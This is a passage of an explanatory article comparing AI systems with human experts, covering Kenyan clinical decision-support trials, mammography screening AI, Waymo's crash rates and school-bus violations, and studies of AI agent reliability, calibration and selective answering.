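The Gates Foundation funded a second trial in the same network, which began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

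This time the main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days a patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events. Neither group knew which clinicians had AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the adjusted result was not significant either.

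The slightly higher failure rate probably became a lower one because of differences in case mix, which random assignment was supposed to balance. The trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than thousands of patients, and the clinicians in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

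An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose that AI prevents a fifth of treatment failures at each of two clinics, but most of the clinicians with AI work at the clinic with sicker patients:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
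| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but the totals make AI look worse. The adjusted figure in the Kenyan trial is therefore probably the better estimate, although, unlike a simple count, it depends on a statistical model. MASAI had much less of this problem because it randomised individual women.

The trial was also too small to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, a trial would need about 85,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the reduction, and more to allow for randomising clinicians.

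The trial shows that a very large benefit from AI within two weeks is unlikely, since the estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. It doesn't prove that AI makes no difference. Unlike MASAI, it didn't set a non-inferiority margin in advance, and choosing one after seeing the results would make the test too easy to pass.

The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, physicians were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decisions. But when the researchers checked particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure got a diagnosis, they found no improvement. Some of these groups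 were small, so the researchers could have missed a real effect. Still, the contrast is a reason to suspect that AI improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave.

The assistant may also matter most for a few patients who hardly affect the average. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch a child's illness she would have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One such case among thousands of coughs and fevers would barely change a failure rate of 2%. But stories like this can't establish a benefit, because nobody notices the patients whose clinicians were distracted by pointless alerts.

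Experts in Agweyu and colleagues' trial rated 92% of the red alerts they reviewed as safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the alerts, and unlike in the earlier study, they received no extra incentives to do so. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice to busy clinicians, which is what a clinic needs to know before buying the assistant, but it is weaker evidence of how good the advice was.

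### Whether anyone has tested AI alone

MASAI and both Kenyan studies compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't. A radiologist read every scan in MASAI and decided whom to recall, and a clinical officer treated every patient in Kenya. None of these results shows that an AI system makes fewer errors than a doctor. They also can't show whether clinicians improved the AI system's decisions or made them worse, because no group received those decisions unchanged.

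Other screening studies have given AI more independence. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI system read scans separately from two radiologists, who couldn't see its results. It could send a scan for discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious, but it couldn't recall a woman by itself.

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Under its AI strategy, the system cleared about two-thirds of the scans without a radiologist, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. This strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women, failing the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. The researchers applied both strategies to the same women, so radiologists still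 read the scans the AI had cleared.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to support replacing radiologists with autonomous AI "has not been produced". The trial in which a voice-based system adjusted patients' insulin comes closer to testing AI alone, but it did not test diagnosis.

MASAI's figures give a rough idea of what partial autonomy would involve. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists recalled 259 with low risk scores of 1 to 7, and six of them had cancer. If the AI system had cleared everyone with those scores by itself, there would have been 253 fewer false alarms and six more missed cancers. The overall error rate would have fallen by more than a third, and radiologists would have had about two-thirds less reading. Some of the 259 had reported a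 lump or another symptom, so a sensible programme would still examine them. For the others, whether the change is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary recalls a woman would accept to avoid one missed cancer. A woman who would accept more than about 42 should prefer that a radiologist keep reading the low-risk scans, even though this produces more errors.

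## Driverless cars: safer than which driver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, whereas clinicians stayed involved in all the mammography and Kenyan trials. The taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, so the company's claim to outperform human drivers is based on far more real-world use than any claim about diagnosis.

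Comparing driverless cars with human drivers depends much less on an answer key than comparing AI systems with doctors, because a crash is easier to confirm than a correct diagnosis. But the human baseline is harder to establish, because human drivers include drunk and sober people, on quiet suburban roads and in city centres, and many of them don't report their crashes.

### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

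Waymo publishes its number of crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, next to an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about nine, which is still 85% below the human figure.

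The result has been stable as the mileage grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes in a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash.

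The method comes from a 2024 paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They took police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, kept only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and divided the crash count by the miles people drove there.

The human crash rate is based on the number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts only its own cars and their miles, so the fair comparison is with the rate per driver. Using the rate per crash would make human drivers look much safer than they are, because the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

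Waymo and human drivers also report crashes differently. For most of this period, Waymo had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, about even minor scrapes, while NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury rate by 0.68. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities, but even without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be 74% lower than the human rate.

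Finally, Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most. The Microsoft comparison needed the same standardisation, by type of patient instead of district. Waymo can't standardise by time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

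Teoh and colleagues removed trivial crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. But Teoh and colleagues judged that people would have reported at most 64 of the 372. Counting only those 64 gives Waymo a rate of 1.28, which is 68% lower than the human rate.

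Deciding which crashes are worth reporting is subjective, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. But Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of its crashes were worth reporting, more than three times as many as the researchers counted. Their estimate of 81% fewer injury crashes is also very close to Waymo's own.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had only two crashes there. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

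The choice of streets probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues averaged human crashes over each whole urban area. The table below compares their human injury rates, corrected for unreported crashes as Waymo does, with Waymo's benchmarks.

| City | IIHS human rate, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

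The two methods give almost the same benchmark in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the IIHS's. If Waymo's cars drive mostly in the dense centre, where crashes are common, its benchmark is the fairer one. But more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers are in San Francisco, so the total depends heavily on this adjustment. With the IIHS figures for San Francisco and Austin, Waymo's reduction would still be large, but it would be about 70% instead of 82%, and the number of injury crashes avoided would be about 420 instead of 841.

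### Newer cars, other drivers and empty seats

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than those driving the latest cars, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. This is a good answer to some critics who, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

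Some people also suspect that Waymo's cars brake unexpectedly, causing other drivers to run into them. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an Understanding AI article, examines the company's accounts of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone ran into it from another direction. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were mostly too cautious. One car mistakenly entered a freeway it wasn't qualified to use and stopped in a lane, and two other vehicles collided while passing it.

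If odd braking by Waymos were causing many crashes, other drivers would hit them from behind more often than they hit each other. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile, although the confidence interval just included no difference.

A better objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, with no passenger to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. In the IIHS data, 6 of 31 crashes involving an empty Waymo caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of 33 when someone was inside. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, Waymo's injury rate would have been almost 40% higher, but still about 74% below the human rate.

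Miles driven without a passenger also make Waymo's crash rate look better per mile than per journey. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, it has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, 64% below the human rate. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo where a robotaxi replaces an ordinary taxi, since taxis also drive empty between fares.

### Why deaths need so many miles

None of these figures measures deaths alone. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

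A simple rule shows how many miles it would take. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A hospital that has treated 300 patients without a death can therefore rule out only death rates above about 1%.

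Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. For the upper bound to be no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would show only that the fleet was probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

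Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. In September, according to the news report *Data*, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Neither death appears to be Waymo's fault. But the human figures include every driver involved in a fatal crash, whether or not they were at fault, so a fair comparison has to include these two.

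Waymo's total of three crashes with a serious injury or death implies that two or three were fatal, unless a police report is missing. Kalra and Paddock's national death rate is a poor benchmark for a city fleet. A better one comes from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

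If Waymo's true rate were the same as theirs, it would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. So its record suggests it is involved in fewer deaths, but the evidence falls short of the usual statistical standard. The far stronger evidence on serious injuries makes a lower death rate more likely, though it can't prove one. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If it keeps up that pace and still has one fatal crash per 136 million miles, the evidence should meet the standard in about a year.

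This calculation treats every mile as an independent trial of the same system. But Waymo keeps changing its software, so safe miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. And because all its cars share the software, one bad update could cause the same mistake across the fleet.

### Four standards of safety

The average driver is the easiest standard to measure. Waymo defends it by arguing that its cars are joining existing traffic, so comparing them with the average driver shows whether they improve on the status quo. Teoh and colleagues agree that the question is legitimate, but note that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

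The average driver could crash much more often than a careful one. Suppose people drive a tenth of all miles drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and crash ten times as often on those miles as on the rest. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times the rate for careful driving. A car that crashed 30% less often than the average driver would still crash a third more often than a careful driver.

Waymo would probably still have a lower overall injury rate if it were compared only with careful drivers. To match it, a careful driver would have to be in 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, and even careful drivers get hit by other people. But nobody has measured this directly, because there are no good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said it wanted a benchmark based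 on a "nominal safe driver". It now uses one in simulations, but not for its published crash rates.

Passengers might care more about how a driverless car compares with the taxi or Uber driver who would otherwise have picked them up. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) attempted that comparison in San Francisco when Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo says no public data would support such a comparison across a wide range of crashes today.

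The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The "careful and competent" standard resembles the test for the offence of careless driving, which applies to how someone drove on one occasion. A car with an excellent average safety record could still do something that no careful and competent driver would do.

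In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving required a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated cars should cause less harm than human drivers. If they do, the commission said, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep them off the road. This is close to Meehl's argument for using whichever method makes fewer errors. But the commission also put protecting individuals ahead of utilitarian calculations, so it didn't think that reducing total harm would justify everything a car might do.

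Safety engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. They identify the ways a system could cause harm and present evidence that they have reduced each risk to a level society would accept. A low total risk isn't enough to show this, because it can include a risk that would be easy to remove. Waymo says its crash comparisons aren't meant to establish that its cars are "safe enough". It decides that through a separate safety review before it releases new software.

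### Negligence and the stopped school buses

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen have argued that a better average does not excuse negligent driving. If a woman with 40 years of perfect driving runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether she took reasonable care at that junction. Her record might reduce her sentence, but it won't make running the light acceptable. Koopman and Widen think the company behind a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care.

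Waymo's behaviour around school buses is a good test of this argument. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus displays flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. A lawyer for the Austin school district wrote that one car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

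Waymo updated its software by November 2025 to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, and in December it formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district recorded five violations in November after the updates. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall.

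NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had occurred after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

None of the 23 violations affects Waymo's crash rates, because no car hit anyone. The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the violations were harmless. By the 3/n rule, 23 violations without an injury are compatible with a risk of up to about one in eight, per violation, of injuring a child. The real risk is surely much lower, but 23 violations are too few to show that.

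Waymo said in January that it was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports investigators' account of a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. Waymo's claim may be true, but nobody can check it without violation rates for its cars and for human drivers on the same routes. Waymo says only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week.

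Even if it is true, Koopman's argument holds. Waymo can't excuse passing school buses by citing an 82% reduction in injuries, just as the five other drivers couldn't excuse it by pointing out that many people do it. Waymo's position was worse than theirs in that the school district had told it about the problem in writing, but better in that a software fix that works corrects every car at once, while a fine corrects at most one driver.

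A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 is less clear. A child ran into the street near her school from behind a stopped vehicle, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked and hit her at under 6 mph, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. A careful driver is the right comparison for judging negligence, but Waymo's comparison seems to begin when the child appeared, with the car already travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a line of cars dropping off children. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars behave in school zones.

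### The cost of delay

The strongest reply to critics of driverless cars is that keeping the cars off the road also injures people. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, complains that people expect them to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths human drivers cause.

Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year. Its published crash rates imply that if human drivers drove all those miles instead, there would be about 620 more injury crashes a year, including about 40 with a serious injury or death. If they drove only half as many miles, because they wouldn't need the ones Waymo drives without passengers, there would still be about 240 more injury crashes, including about 19 serious ones. A regulator that suspended the whole service for a year over the school buses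 would probably cause more harm than it prevented.

But this is only an argument against banning the cars, and Waymo can still be held responsible for what they do. People are allowed to drive, yet they are also fined, sued and sometimes disqualified. Liability needn't delay the cars much, because a company whose cars injure few people will have few claims to pay.

The Austin school district wanted a pause, not a ban. Suppose the pause would have shifted 100,000 miles a month from Waymo to human drivers. Waymo's figures for Austin imply that this would have led to about one extra injury crash every four months. The case for a pause depends on whether the violations were likely to injure children more often or more seriously than that. Waymo could have helped answer this by publishing how often its cars passed stopped buses before and after each fix.

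## Repeated runs of AI agents: whether a wrong answer can be recognised in the single case

A wrong diagnosis usually looks just like a right one on the day the patient receives it, whereas a driverless car's crash is obvious at once to the people involved. A better average is a good reason to choose a system, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. To trust that answer before the outcome is known, the patient or the hospital needs some sign of how likely it is to be wrong.

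### Two systems that are both right 90% of the time

Suppose two systems each diagnose 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. The fixed system fails on the same 100 patients in every run. The random system has a 10% chance of failing on any patient, and each run is independent of the others.

A hospital can improve the random system by running it three times and taking the majority answer, which is right if at least two of the three runs are right:

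$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

The number of errors falls from 100 to 28. The three runs will all be right for 729 patients and all wrong for one, so a doctor could concentrate on the other 270, where the runs disagree. With the fixed system, three runs give the same answers as one, so their agreement adds no evidence that an answer is right.

The fixed system is still safer if someone can identify the patients it fails on. If all 100 have the same unusual rash, the hospital can send everyone with that rash to a doctor and use the system for the other 900 without error. Repeating the test will never help these patients if nobody can identify them, as can happen when a system reading chest X-rays does poorly on some groups of patients.

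Real systems fall somewhere in between. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran a product called Doctorina twice on 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. Most of the authors work for the company behind it. The main run named the correct diagnosis in 123 cases and the repeat run in 121. The published totals imply this breakdown:

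| | Repeat run right | Repeat run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main run right | 111 | 12 |
| Main run wrong | 10 | 17 |

If Doctorina's errors were random, the second run would have repeated only about five of the main run's 27 errors. It repeated 17, so Doctorina is closer to a system that gets the same cases wrong every time. A second run still gives some warning. The main run was wrong in 45% of the 22 cases where only one run was right, compared with 13% of the rest. In five of those 22 cases, one run failed to produce a valid answer, which can be noticed without a second run. But the second run would give no warning of the 17 repeated errors unless the two runs gave different wrong diagnoses.

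### Twelve measures of reliability

The most thorough study of this problem concerns AI agents doing office tasks rather than medicine. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

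Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four properties from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised 12 measures of them:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. Each agent did every task five times.
- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when the researchers reword the instructions, change the format of the data or make a fifth of the agent's tool calls fail.
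- **Predictability** is how well the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after finishing, matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks a rule, for instance by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm that could do. A language model judged this.

The measure of consistent results gives an agent a score of $(2p - 1)^2$ on each task, where $p$ is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The fixed system described above would score 1, and the random one would average about 0.71 with five runs per task. Since an agent that failed every task would also score 1, consistency is valuable only in an agent that is accurate or whose failures people can anticipate.

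Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of models, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even though the researchers had switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the settings allowed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the same request was worded casually, much as scores on NOHARM fell when physicians changed minor details.

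The comparison with accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built the overall score. The score includes robustness to broken tools and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum and couldn't improve much. The separate measures are more informative. Safety improved noticeably, while consistency improved little. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The study also used only one agent design for each set of tasks and didn't measure how consistent people are.

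An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so one objection is that reliability will follow as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues reply that accuracy guarantees perfect consistency only at 100%. Under the formula, over many runs, an agent with 60% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.04 to 1 for consistency. The lowest possible score rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy therefore ensures high consistency only in nearly perfect agents, not in one that is right 60% or even 90% of the time.

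### What a higher success rate costs

A user can make an agent more reliable by giving it shorter tasks, but the price is steep. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of ruining its work in every minute, and completes half of all tasks that take 10 hours. Its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is then:

$$0.5^{\,t/10}$$

Someone who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time can give it tasks of up to about 3.2 hours. If they need it to succeed 99% of the time, the limit is about nine minutes. These two limits and the 10-hour figure all describe the same agent, and which one matters depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone would catch it.

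Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent's confidence were a good guide to its errors, people could check only the doubtful answers. Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a guide it is. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so a calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it by how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so confidence assigned at random would score about 50%.

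The table shows three invented systems, each of which gets 900 of 1,000 answers right.

| System | Confidence in 800 answers (8 wrong) | Confidence in 200 answers (92 wrong) | Calibrated | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% | 90% | Yes | 50% |
| Informative | 99% | 54% | Yes | 90% |
| Underconfident | 70% | 60% | No | 90% |

The uniform system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because it is the same for every answer. A hospital with time to check 200 of the system's answers would have to choose them at random, and would find about 20 of the 100 errors. With either of the other systems, it could check the 200 least confident answers and would find 92.

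The underconfident system works as well as the informative one for this purpose because the hospital only needs to rank the answers by confidence. A patient with a single answer also needs the confidence to be calibrated, because a stated confidence of 70% would alarm them unnecessarily if the answer had a 99% chance of being right.

Calibration improved in the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, especially Anthropic's, although agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, accepting only the most confident answers made little difference to accuracy, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. These estimates are rough, because an agent that solves 80% of 26 tasks fails only about five.

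Errors in the answer key also affect these measures. Agents looked worse calibrated on the full version of τ-bench than on the 26 checked tasks, because a faulty key marks some confident, correct answers as wrong.

The study's overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result, which combines calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, so the uniform system (0.09) scores better than the underconfident one (about 0.13), even though the underconfident one would help a hospital find more than four times as many errors. A buyer who wants to know which answers to check needs a separate measure of discrimination.

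### Passing doubtful cases to a person

In selective answering, a system answers the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If it answers a share $c$ of cases with accuracy $a$, and the person has accuracy $h$ on the rest, the overall accuracy is:

$$ca + (1 - c)h$$

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a system for orthopaedic notes that was right in 71.5% of cases when it answered all of them. When it declined to answer cases that failed a set of checks, it answered 72.3% of all cases and was right in 84.4% of those. These figures imply that it had been right in only about 38% of the cases it declined, so the checks caught many of its errors. A doctor who was right in more than 38% of the declined cases would improve the overall result, but the study used past records and no doctor took those cases over.

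The best medical evidence for selective answering comes from Dutch breast screening. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study of 41,469 past mammograms. The researchers used half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The system gave each scan a cancer score and a separate uncertainty estimate, and it classed its reading as certain for about 38% of scans. If it alone had read those and two radiologists had read the rest, the programme would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 6.7 under normal reading, and recalled almost the same number of women.

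On the scans the system was certain about, a woman with cancer had a higher score than a woman without it 96% of the time, compared with 87% on the scans it was uncertain about. Cancer was about as common in both groups, so the system wasn't simply certain about the healthy women. It was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so their scans would more often have still gone to two radiologists.

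The calculation used readings the radiologists had made without AI, when they read every scan. It therefore assumed that they would read a scan the same way after an AI system had passed it to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that kind of assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Clinicians first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. The AI system showed half the clinicians all its predictions. For the other half, it withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

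The table covers only the decisions on which the system was wrong or withheld its prediction:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so poor selection can't explain this. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about heart failure as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction didn't mean this. They may also have concentrated on the conditions for which the system showed a prediction.

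Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. With AI, the share of missed treatments was 2 points higher among clinicians who had used such tools before and 13 points higher among the others, but the study was too small to test that difference. The effect may also be weaker in mammography, where the system passes on the whole scan and shows no partial answer to distract the reader.

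Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study made more correct decisions when the system withheld a wrong prediction than when it showed one, and they could still benefit from its correct predictions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it", which is too strong as a general rule. But a hospital can't estimate the benefit of deferral by adding the system's accuracy on the cases it keeps to doctors' usual accuracy on the rest.

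Selective answering also fails if the system rarely indicates uncertainty. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on multiple-choice medical questions, sometimes with a key detail removed and sometimes with an extra option to abstain. Even highly accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Adding the option to abstain made models more cautious than removing the detail did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. The study excluded OpenAI's reasoning models, which may behave differently, because they don't provide the probabilities it needed.

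Machcha and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a list just long enough to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. A long list means the model is unsure. But the 90% is also an average, so the list could miss the right answer far more often for unusual patients.

### Errors that systems and doctors share

Another way to find doubtful cases is to ask several systems. Nkansah and colleagues also gave their 150 cases to Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 19 of Doctorina's 27 errors, at least one of these models gave the right diagnosis, so checking against a second model could often have cast doubt on the wrong answer.

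In the other eight cases, all five systems were wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect all five to fail in about one case in 1,000. All five were right in 70 cases, so if they gave the same wrong diagnosis in each of the eight, about one unanimous answer in ten would be wrong.

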